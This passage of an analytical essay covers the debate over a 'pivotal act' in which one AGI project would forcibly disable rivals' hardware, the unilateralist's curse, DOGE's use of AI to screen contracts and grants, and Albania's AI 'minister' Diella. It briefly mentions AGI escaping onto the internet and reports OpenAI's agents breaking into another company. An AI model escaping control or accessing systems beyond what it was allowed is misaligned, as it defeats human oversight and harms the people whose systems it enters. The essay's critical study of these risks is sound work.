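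Critch mainly argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The project must hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, which makes other institutions reluctant to work with it. As the team grows, its members start to suspect that some colleagues will not go along with the plan. Some staff leave for rival companies, which then learn that the project is willing to destroy their property. The rivals become afraid, race harder and take more risks. If the project gets a powerful AI, its team will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them, and may act rashly.

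The project would also have good reason to keep its plan secret, so outsiders could not spot mistakes in it. In the example of the two developers, a rival that expected an attack would place little value on the other's success, so both would hurry. The prospect of a pivotal act could then create some of the danger used to justify it.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware by force in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It could show these to influential outsiders, who might then help regulate the technology.

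Critch developed an alternative to one project acting alone in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). In his example, several states and companies might each build part of a system of electromagnetic pulse emitters, which would disable computers that appeared to be running rogue AI. He calls this a pivotal process because many institutions would bring about the change in stages. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak, safe AI could perform a pivotal act, and sees this as a reason no single project should attempt one.

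Yudkowsky replied that the alternative sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen the example of burning GPUs to be frank about how alarming such measures are. Another commenter asked what an American system would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia, where acting on a false alarm could mean attacking another country.

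Yudkowsky is right that spreading the work over many institutions does not make it peaceful, but it does affect accountability. A state that builds part of the system can ask questions, demand changes or withdraw, and none of these options exists when one project acts alone. Critch claimed only that his process would be safer and more feasible, not that it would succeed.

Another reader replied to Critch that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. This reader said that supporters of a pivotal act expect most organisations to remain unconcerned about AI, so giving the job to the United Nations won't help if nobody can persuade it to care. But the reader agreed that advocating aggressive action by one project does harm. A third reader asked whether a safe AGI would need to stop its rivals at all, since it could help people develop vaccines, deter attacks and reach agreements, but then conceded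 that less cautious projects might overtake the safe one.

Some critics would drop the idea of a decisive act altogether. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter compares AI to a nuclear power station, where safety comes mostly from many layers of protection and little from heroic interventions. The reply was that AGI is new, so what usually works for complex systems may not work for it. That may be true, but AGI's novelty also makes any confident plan harder to justify, including one for a pivotal act.

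### Persuading governments

Much of the dispute depends on whether governments can be persuaded in time. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the danger, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. MIRI now seeks such a halt. In its 2024 communications strategy, it says its objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and calls this the most viable path.

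*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) describes a treaty drafted by MIRI researchers that would limit the scale of AI training, restrict some research and verify compliance. Superintelligence here means AI much more capable than people at all intellectual work. The researchers believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will does not yet exist. MIRI wants the United States to lead the effort, and Soares would let work on narrower systems continue, such as AI for cancer research.

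This plan still involves force. Abecassis compares the proposed treaty to a defensive military coalition of former rivals against a common threat. But governments would decide when to use that force, and the democratic ones would answer to their voters. The burden would still fall mainly on a small group of AI companies and their staff, so Olson's argument gives reason to expect heavy lobbying against the treaty.

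Events in 2026 gave the political route some support. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit superintelligence and require the government to seek an international ban. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced legislation with a similar aim. Miotti says the resignation of an Anthropic employee, who warned of extinction, alerted lawmakers to the danger after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. By then even the heads of some AI companies were calling for slower AI development.

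Critch was therefore partly right that evidence could persuade outsiders, although an accident and a resignation seem to have done more to persuade them than any planned demonstration. A bill is still much less than a worldwide halt, and someone who expects disaster within a year or two could reasonably doubt that legislation will arrive in time.

### The unilateralist's curse

If governments do not act, several projects might each become able to carry out a pivotal act, and each would judge for itself whether to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analysed this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to happen when any one of several well-meaning actors can do it alone. In their model, each actor estimates the value of an act with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate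 is positive. A harmful act therefore happens if even the most optimistic actor alone mistakenly judges its value to be positive. The winner of an auction often overpays for the same reason.

Suppose ten actors each have a 0.05 chance of favouring a harmful act and a 0.6 chance of favouring a good one, and their errors are independent. The probability that all ten reject a harmful act is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so if any one of them is allowed to act alone, a harmful act goes ahead about 40 per cent of the time. The last column below gives the chance of a wrong result, either doing a harmful act or missing a good one, when half of all proposed acts are harmful.

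| Rule | A harmful act happens | A good act happens | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten may act | 40% | 99.99% | 20% |
| Four must agree | 0.1% | 95% | 3% |
| Six must agree | About 3 in a million | 63% | 18% |
| All ten must agree | Practically never | 0.6% | 50% |
| One actor decides alone | 5% | 60% | 22.5% |

Requiring six votes is better in both respects than relying on one actor. Requiring unanimity prevents harm but also nearly all good acts, which is the usual complaint about consensus procedures. With these numbers, requiring four votes is the best of the rules shown, so even the case for acting against a majority does not support acting alone.

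Requiring four votes gives up only about five percentage points of the good acts and removes nearly all the harmful ones. The first rule would be better only if good acts were far more common than harmful ones, or if missing a good act were far worse than doing harm. A believer in the pivotal act might prefer the first rule because they think missing the one act that could save the world would be fatal.

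The last row applies only to an actor the others have chosen in advance, not to the first volunteer, because with ten potential volunteers somebody will come forward for a harmful act 40 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Tullock's single street commissioner differed in the same way from the town where any resident could order repairs. Anyone who wants one AI project to act for everyone therefore has to explain who chooses the project.

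Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each actor gives weight to what the others think before acting alone. Actors can share their evidence, or they can notice that nine equally capable groups have chosen not to act and ask what those groups might know.

### When everyone consults the same AI

The benefit of voting depends on independent errors. If all ten actors follow the advice of the same AI model, they all make the same mistakes, and their ten votes contain no more information than one. If the model is as reliable as one actor, a harmful act happens 5 per cent of the time and a good one 60 per cent of the time, whichever rule they use.

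Even occasional dependence on the same model greatly increases the risk of a harmful act. Suppose the actors think for themselves 99 times out of 100 and all follow the model the remaining time. Under the six-vote rule, the chance of a harmful act rises from about 3 in a million to about 500 in a million. A better model would reduce the shared error, but additional voters would not. Actors can also make the same mistakes without AI, for instance if they trained at the same institutions and read the same forums.

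Groups could use different models, or record their own judgements before they consult one. Different models may still share errors if developers trained them on similar data, so groups would have to test whether the models give wrong answers to the same questions.

### The cost of waiting for a vote

The table also leaves out the time that voting takes. Suppose one actor can decide at once, while ten need several weeks, and the danger may strike before they finish. A good act happens 60 per cent of the time with the single actor and 63 per cent with the six-vote rule, so a chance of just over 5 per cent that the vote comes too late cancels that advantage. The four-vote rule keeps its advantage until that chance reaches about 37 per cent. Speed must also be weighed against harm, because the single actor does harmful acts much more often.

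The group could do much of its voting before an emergency, agreeing on what evidence would justify an act, who would carry it out and when that power would end. Only the evidence would then need checking once the danger appeared. This would be difficult because members would have to describe a danger that nobody has yet seen, and do so clearly enough for others to recognise it.

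## The Department of Government Efficiency and its use of AI

No AI project has attempted a pivotal act, so the case for one rests on prediction. The closest real example of a small group using AI against a problem of concentrated costs is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). President Donald Trump created it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, to shrink the US federal government. Elon Musk led it for its first few months.

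Federal spending resembles the example of the ten losers because every contract and grant has a holder with a strong reason to defend it, while cancelling it saves each taxpayer very little. DOGE differed from the self-appointed project in Yudkowsky's argument in that an elected president backed it.

### What DOGE was allowed to do

Trump's executive order established DOGE by renaming an existing technology office, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service and setting up a temporary organisation that was to end on 4 July 2026. Despite its name, DOGE was not a department. Agencies also had to form DOGE teams of at least four people: a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. According to TRT World's *Judge rules Trump's DOGE must disclose records, citing 'unprecedented' authority*, the orders gave DOGE no power to carry out its own recommendations. Its formal role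 was to advise the agencies, which made the decisions.

DOGE's influence was much greater than that suggests. Musk boasted on 3 February 2025 that he had fed the foreign aid agency, USAID, "into the wood chipper". By 7 February USAID had put 2,140 employees on leave, and it eventually kept 611 for legally required duties. About 75,000 federal workers, 3 per cent of the workforce, accepted a resignation offer that DOGE had recommended.

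Whether DOGE advised or decided matters legally. The administration says DOGE was purely advisory and therefore not covered by the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. But an adviser cannot cancel a grant, and SDNY Blog reports that Judge Colleen McMahon, in a case about humanities grants, found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority". If she is right, DOGE used powers that nobody had given it while claiming an adviser's exemption from records requests.

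DOGE also gained unusual access to data. Between 20 January and 6 March 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gave 20 DOGE people access to at least 14 of its systems, which held records on tens of millions of current, former and prospective employees. Nearly all the permissions were at administrator level, and some people received them before finishing their privacy training, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*. Career staff who ran the databases temporarily lost access. OPM's internal investigation later found no evidence that DOGE personnel had copied or exported the records of the plaintiffs who sued over the access.

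### Screening contracts for veterans' services

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and says it has about 76,000 contracts. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. At the VA, DOGE turned to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He started on 17 March and wrote the first version of an AI tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and showed it to outside experts. It worked as follows:

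1. The program gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of a contract, or about 2,500 words.
2. It asked the model to extract basic details, including the contract's number and total value.
3. In a second pass over the same opening pages, it asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. The instructions told the model to spare "direct patient care" and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves, along with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes.
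4. Lavingia gave the resulting list to VA employees, with the "munchable" contracts at the top.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases, so no model was needed to find them. The tool also flagged internet service for VA offices, on the grounds that connectivity was not direct patient care. It marked another contract as "munchable" even though it had found none of the details it searched for. That contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely.

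Some of these mistakes came from the technology. Lavingia had to use older OpenAI models that the VA had already paid for, and newer ones could have read far more of each document. Other mistakes came from the instructions, which did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits". ProPublica found that when Lavingia clarified the instructions in response to earlier errors, he addressed only cases where the tool had flagged too few contracts. He thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough.

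The instruction about in-house work also conflicted with other government policy. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts because VA employees could supposedly take over the work, but the VA had a hiring freeze and was aiming to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs.

Lavingia said that no contract ended "without human review" and that VA staff corrected the wrong values. The VA said its career employees could stop any termination they thought would harm services to veterans, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on Lavingia's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations, because the VA had other lists too.

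The first large round of VA contract cuts came before the tool existed. On 21 February 2025, VA officials had to review 1,049 contract actions in less than 11 hours. Some offices did not finish, but VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations anyway on 25 February, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026). An internal email sent before Lavingia arrived limited each justification for keeping a contract to 255 characters, about two short sentences. This shows how cursory "human review" could be, though not how carefully employees later checked Lavingia's list.

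In September 2026, the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published a review of 2,210 contract actions. The VA had terminated 435 of them, terminated and then reinstated another 100, and never terminated the other 1,675. It had therefore reversed nearly one in five of its terminations. Of the 435, 86 per cent were for consulting, the sort of spending that DOGE's supporters wanted to cut. The inspector general found that contracting officials had generally followed federal purchasing rules.

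The VA maintains that the terminations did not harm veterans' care or benefits, but critics dispute this. ProPublica reported that Benjamin Ambrose, whose job had been to fix errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits, told lawmakers that nobody was left to do it.

### Screening humanities grants and federal payments

In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which supports scholars, writers and cultural organisations. The grants were worth more than $100 million, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). That is about 30 cents per US resident, but an average of roughly $70,000 per grant.

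DOGE officials had called for a review of Biden-era grants for links to DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that two former DOGE employees admitted using ChatGPT to search for terms such as "DEI", "LGBTQ" and "equity" and flagging the grants it found for termination. This replaced the endowment's established grant review procedure.

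McMahon found no evidence that DOGE employees had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the terminations were unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The law that governs the endowment did not authorise DOGE to end grants, and the cuts also violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). When the government tried to separate its own conduct from the chatbot's, McMahon replied that it could not escape liability "by scapegoating ChatGPT", the Miami Herald reported.

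DOGE's team at the Treasury developed a third screening tool, an automated process to flag federal payments that might conflict with the administration's policies. Nineteen states challenged it, but they did not claim that it had cancelled a payment or identify any payment owed to them that it had frozen. Judge Jeannette Vargas therefore dismissed the challenge in September 2026 without judging the tool itself, according to the conservative site RedState's *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended* (2026). She noted that the executive cannot simply refuse to pay out money that Congress has appropriated in order to advance its own policies, but flagging a payment is not the same as withholding it. Courts can therefore stop a harmful use of such a tool more easily than they can stop a government from building one.

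### What DOGE saved

Musk originally promised to cut $2 trillion. Federal agencies committed a little over $2 trillion to all their contracts, grants and leases in fiscal year 2025, so he would have had to end nearly all of them to meet that target from these categories alone. DOGE's website eventually claimed $215 billion in savings of all kinds, about a tenth of the promise.

Just over half of this, $110 billion, was supposed to come from cancelled contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), named after the web page where DOGE listed the cancellations, examined these claims. DOGE said it calculated the savings from a cancelled contract by subtracting the amount the government had committed so far from the contract's total value. Suppose an agency can spend up to $100 million on a contract, has committed $40 million, and expects to spend $60 million in total. Cancelling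 the contract saves at most $20 million, but DOGE would record $60 million.

DOGE did not apply even this method consistently. Only about 27.5 per cent of the reported contract savings followed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Staggering Incompetence Exposed as Audit Probes Elon Musk's Ghost Government Contract Savings*. The table compares the auditors' findings with some of the claims by DOGE and agencies working with it.

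| Claim | What auditors found |
|---|---|
| $61 billion saved on 13,476 terminated contracts | Contracts behind $27.4 billion of this had not ended as DOGE described |
| About $49 billion saved on grants | The published information was too thin to verify the method behind 96% of it |
| 264 leases ended | 108 were already ending before DOGE existed, and DOGE overstated the total savings by more than $80 million |
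| $10.5 billion saved on Homeland Security contracts | The department spent $1.7 billion in 2025 on other contracts to meet the same needs |
| 446 VA contract actions ended, with a total value of $120.9 billion | The VA had ended 357, and none of the 16 that it valued at $1 billion or more exceeded $150 million |

(The grants figure is what remains of the $110 billion after contracts, since leases account for very little.)

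The largest single error GAO described concerned a contract for computer services at more than 700 military medical facilities. DOGE claimed a saving of $1.76 billion, roughly the contract's listed total value of $1.83 billion minus the $62 million listed as committed. But DOGE had agreed with the military's health agency not to cancel anything, according to Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion by terminating a military health IT* (2026). The claim was still on the website more than a year later.

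Even a real termination may save little, as the Homeland Security figure shows. Most of the cancelled technology contracts ran until 2034, and the department still needed the services. The figures in FedScoop's *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money* (2026) imply that if the department kept spending $1.7 billion a year on replacements, it would use up the whole claimed saving in a little over six years. This is only an illustration, since spending may fall in later years.

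DOGE may still have saved money despite these findings. GAO found potential savings in some of the contracts it examined, and claims that auditors cannot verify may still be true. The VA says its terminations saved more than $1 billion. The inspector general put the total value of the 435 terminated actions at about $1.1 billion, but that figure includes money the VA had already paid, and the office did not calculate any savings. The VA paid little to settle with suppliers. Of the 267 settlements it had completed, 150 cost nothing and the other 117 cost about $10.6 million in total.

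DOGE did not answer GAO's requests for information, and the White House plans no final report on its performance, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Says DOGE ‘Wall of Receipts’ Contains Inaccurate Savings Estimates* (2026). This makes DOGE hard to defend by its output legitimacy, because outsiders cannot tell whether the savings exceeded the losses. After the base closures, auditors could at least say roughly what each round had cost and saved.

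### What the courts decided

The rulings up to late October 2026 did not all go against the government.

| Dispute | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Humanities grants | Terminations ruled unlawful and permanently blocked |
| Access to OPM's employee records | Ruled unlawful, with remedies still to come |
| Access to Treasury payment systems | States won early restrictions, but the judge later dismissed the case |
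| Access to data at three agencies | An appeals court refused by 2 to 1 to block it while the case continued |
| Treasury and OPM data, a separate suit | A judge in Virginia allowed it to proceed |
| DOGE's own records | The Supreme Court will hear the case |

TRT World's *US court allows Trump's DOGE to access sensitive data* explains that the appeals court's decision depended largely on whether the unions that sued could show an injury. People may never know whether they were harmed when a stranger opened their records.

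DOGE's fixed end date also affected the litigation. In the Treasury case, Vargas held that the states' claims about access no longer mattered because the team had disbanded. She did not accept that the government had stopped to avoid a ruling, since Trump had set the end date before anyone sued. Judge Denise Cote reached a different conclusion about OPM on 20 October 2026. She pointed out that the US DOGE Service still exists and that the work described in the order creating the temporary organisation continued after that organisation ended, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*. Many of DOGE's people also stayed in government. One former member of the Treasury team is now the department's chief information officer, and another is chief financial officer of the tax agency.

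An expiry date does less to control a group than one might expect from the history of base closures. When the authority for a round of closures expired, the Pentagon had to ask Congress for another. DOGE had never asked Congress for its authority, so its expiry did not give Congress a chance to refuse a renewal.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, requested DOGE's records in early 2025. A judge ordered disclosure, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to narrow the questions that the group could ask. The Court will probably hear the current appeal in early 2027 and decide it by that summer, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE*. The decision, a year after DOGE ended, may settle whether the public has a right to see its records.

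### The president's mandate and the value of speed

The best argument for DOGE is that voters had elected the president who created it. He could direct or dismiss its staff, and voters could hold his party responsible for what the staff did. Slower methods had also left a great deal of spending unexamined. The VA's press secretary said that, as far as the department knew, nobody had ever reviewed its contracts this way. Lavingia argued that people could not check 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. After he published his code, VA contractors wrote to him to find out how to protect their contracts, which supports Olson's theory of lobbying.

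An election gives a president authority over the executive branch but not Congress's power over spending. Members of Congress are elected too, and they had appropriated the money for the humanities grants. Under McMahon's ruling, the president's mandate could not make up for the missing authority, at least for those grants. A president who wants large cuts can ask Congress to approve them as a single list, much as under the base-closure laws, but that is slower, and speed was DOGE's main advantage.

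Speed is easier to defend when mistakes are reversible. The VA could reinstate a contract, but nobody could undo a failed pivotal act. If most cuts are sound and the bad ones are easy to correct, cutting first and reviewing later may be better than years of study. But the burden of correcting mistakes falls on the people affected. The VA took about six months to restore a contract for auditing the invoices of firms that examine disabled veterans. The humanities grant holders waited 13 months for a ruling, which did not require the government to pay them immediately, according to *Federal Judge Blocks DOGE’s NEH Grant Cancellations as Unconstitutional* from the news aggregator Particle.news.

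Those who lost money also had little chance to object beforehand. The VA called the contracts it cut wasteful, but the government generally ended contracts "for convenience", which requires no finding against the supplier. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, points out that such a termination is not evidence of fraud or poor work. A grant holder whom ChatGPT had linked to DEI had no hearing comparable to that of a town on a base-closure list, which could at least argue that the Pentagon had misapplied its published criteria.

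Congress also had trouble checking the results. In July 2025 the VA told Congress that 1,667 contracts had ended or were about to end, but the inspector general found only 366 terminations, including 17 that the VA later reversed. The list included 974 contracts that the VA had not terminated, for supplies such as artificial limbs and wheelchair ramps. *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a post on the opinionated blog Bureaucracy Times, quotes an official who told the inspector general that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended". In Bovens's terms, accountability had already failed at its first stage, because the forum, Congress, did not have accurate information on which to base its questions.

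### Faults of the tools and faults of the authority

Asking what would have changed if the tools had worked perfectly is a better test of AI's role than blaming it for all of this or excusing it because people made the final decisions.

At the VA, a perfect tool would have read whole contracts, reported the right values and spared the ceiling lifts, but it would not have given officials more time than the 11 hours they had in February, a month before the tool existed. The VA also sent Congress false figures that were no more accurate than the model's. One contract on the May 2025 list appeared at more than $21 billion, about 280 times its estimated value of $74 million. Officials attributed such errors to a faulty dashboard and to employees who did not understand contracting terms.

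Better software would have changed very little in the case of the humanities grants. If ChatGPT had identified every grant related to DEI without a mistake, DOGE would still have lacked the authority to end them, and it would still have been punishing people for their views, and might have done so more thoroughly.

Proper authority would not have fixed the tools either. If a commission created by Congress to cut VA contracts had used Lavingia's program, the program would have flagged the same office internet service. But the commission would have had published criteria and a hearing where a hospital could explain why it needed ceiling lifts.

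AI made the shortage of time for review worse. Lavingia produced his list within weeks. If an expert needs two hours to assess a contract properly, 2,000 flagged contracts require 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. A faster tool produces more cases to review without adding people who understand them. Officials then have to hire more reviewers, accept a longer delay or approve cuts they have not really examined. Hiring reduces the savings and waiting slows the process, so a group under pressure to show results will be tempted to approve the cuts without proper review.

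The AI's instructions were easier to inspect than the decisions of the people using it. With Musk's approval, Lavingia published a version of his program, so anyone could read the instructions and see their flaws. But VA employees told ProPublica that they could not find out who had made the final decision to end particular contracts.

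## Albania's AI minister and the dispute over letting AI govern

DOGE used AI to choose what to cut, but officials still signed the terminations. Albania appeared to go further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Diella was to take charge of public procurement, the purchase of goods, services and building work with public money.

Rigged tenders are an example of what Wilson called client politics, so taxpayers usually put little pressure on governments to end them. But Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU expects it to fight corruption. Diella's supporters believed it could make tenders "100 per cent" free of corruption, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

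### From website assistant to minister

Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* in El País (Uruguay). Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Its avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who says she agreed to appear on the website but not to play a minister. She is seeking €1 million from the government, which denies misusing her likeness. A Tirana court refused to suspend the avatar in early 2026 but let the case go ahead.

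The presidential decree that appointed Rama on 12 September 2025 also made him responsible for setting up and operating a "virtual minister". Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that six days later the government used Rama's speaking time to play parliament a recorded speech by the avatar, Diella. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Diella received no ministry building, staff or budget.

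Diella still does most of its work on the website, where it finds the service a citizen asks for and helps prepare the document. The government claims more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 electronically stamped documents since January 2025, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

Diella's role in tenders is mostly a plan. Almost a year after the appointment, the head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. In November 2026 Rama announced that work could begin on the new procurement system. According to the government's account, MIA's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would collect each firm's records from more than 40 public registers. It would also supervise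 how officials write tender specifications, set price limits and evaluate bids, but people would still make the decisions.

Rama also said that contracts negotiated without prior notice fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in 2025, and that 23 per cent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3 per cent in the EU. This may be real progress, but Diella can't have caused it, because nobody had yet built the procurement system. Koha reports that in a December 2025 analysis, experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with more efficient and impartial tender decisions, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the procurement chief's account.

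### Who answers for its decisions

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry without the power to do so. The court dismissed the request on 8 October 2026 without ruling on whether the arrangement was constitutional, and it published its reasons a month later. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains that the case failed on two preliminary points. The passages concerned one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule that the court could review. The members had also not shown that the decrees interfered with their own powers.

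In the view of the court's majority, Diella is a software platform with no legal personality, and the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet, so Albania legally has no AI minister. The court added that using a technological tool cannot create, extend or transfer a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body to whom the law gives the power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists further conditions, including a clear legal basis, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

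Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. They have a point even if the majority read the decrees correctly. Voters who believe that a minister called Diella awarded a bad contract may not know whom to blame, and parliament cannot question or dismiss a program as it can a minister.

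The decree makes Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, but El País (Uruguay) reports that no one was ever named as legally responsible for its decisions. If the court's principle holds, a firm that lost because of a wrong score would presumably have to pursue the official who signed the award. In December 2025 the human-rights and research groups KShH and SCiDEV (2025) found that Albania's existing rules on AI offered technical guidance but no clear legal duties and no mechanism for oversight or responsibility.

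### The investigation of AKSHI

On 16 December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director and her deputy, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The two officials were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders to favour a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

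Authorities have seized assets worth more than €40 million, but prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused by August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). According to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*, the investigation was still under way in October, when the former director had to report to prosecutors twice a month. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and there is no sign that anyone has used the platform to commit a crime.

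The accusations may turn out to be wrong, but they help in judging the case for Diella because they describe in some detail how people allegedly rigged tenders.

### An evaluator without cousins

Rama's main argument is that Diella has no personal interests. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025) quotes him as saying, "She has no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania." The argument has some merit, because in a country of about 2.3 million people, an official who scores bids may well know one of the bidders. Software has no relatives to help, cannot spend a bribe, and can apply the same rule to every bid.

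But Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports prosecutors' allegations that the accused favoured certain companies through unlawful criteria and frightened competitors into dropping their appeals. Neither alleged method depended on a biased evaluator, so an impartial one would not have stopped them.

Suppose two firms bid for a contract, and each gets separate scores out of 100 for price and experience. Firm A is expensive but experienced, so it scores 70 for price and 95 for experience. Firm B is cheaper but newer, so it scores 95 for price and 60 for experience.

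| Weight of price and experience | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 80 | 81 | Firm B |
| 50% and 50% | 82.5 | 77.5 | Firm A |

An AI could calculate both rows without error or favouritism, but an official with a cousin at Firm A could still favour the firm just by choosing the second set of weights, and could defend the choice by saying that experience matters. If an AI proposes the weights instead, the official can influence the instructions it receives or the examples it learns from. A few lines of instructions can matter a lot, as they did when DOGE screened veterans' contracts.

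The discretion therefore moves from the people who score bids to those who build, instruct and maintain the system. It also becomes more concentrated, because someone who can alter a national system could bias every tender, while a dishonest evaluator can bias only the ones he scores. The people with this power over Diella work at AKSHI or answer to the prime minister. Some of the largest firms that bid for public work may also supply the state's technology.

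An official who can freely overrule the system can do so to favor a relative. If officials cannot overrule it, the people who maintain the system control the final decision. A reasonable compromise would let officials depart from a recommendation only if they publish their reasons. The government could also set the criteria before bids arrive, record who changes the system's instructions and when, and let an outside body run the same bids through the system again. Such a rerun could make a well-designed system easier to check than the evaluation committee it replaces, which cannot repeat its deliberations in this way.

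Rama has accepted part of this. In November 2026 he said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. (Gjoni is a second AI system for procurement.) That safeguard works only if losing bidders dare to complain, and the alleged kidnapping puts that in doubt.

### Do people accept decisions by AI?

Even an honest system needs people to accept its decisions, and survey results on this vary greatly with the question asked. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Among the Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, but 69 per cent of people in Britain were against. The Pew Research Center questioned 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People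 and Society*. About six in ten wanted AI to play no role in deciding how to govern the country, but about seven in ten accepted at least a small role for it in looking for fraud in claims for government benefits.

To isolate the effect of who decides, Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, gave each of 572 people one of three accounts, in which EU politicians decided alone, AI decided alone, or they decided together. People thought politicians deciding alone gave citizens the most say. They saw no difference in the quality of the process or its results between politicians deciding alone and politicians deciding with AI. They tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

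People sometimes prefer algorithms to humans for narrower decisions. *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions* (Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 304 students at a German university, who rated an algorithm as fairer than human selectors at deciding admissions. Diella's planned work of scoring bids is more like deciding admissions than governing a country, so its title of minister may make it harder to accept than the work would.

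None of these people had lost anything, whereas English school-leavers did in August 2020, when the exams regulator used a statistical model to set grades because the pandemic had cancelled exams. The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades that teachers had recommended for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. Students protested in the streets, and the government went back to the teachers' grades within four days. The model was simple and not modern AI, but the episode makes the German students' answers look less reliable as a forecast.

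*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports a large number of experiments in which people's willingness to accept a decision depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on how the authorities had reached it. A survey that asks only about the procedure therefore leaves out the factor that matters more for acceptance. Answers may also depend on whom people imagine the AI replacing, since someone who distrusts local politicians may prefer almost any alternative.

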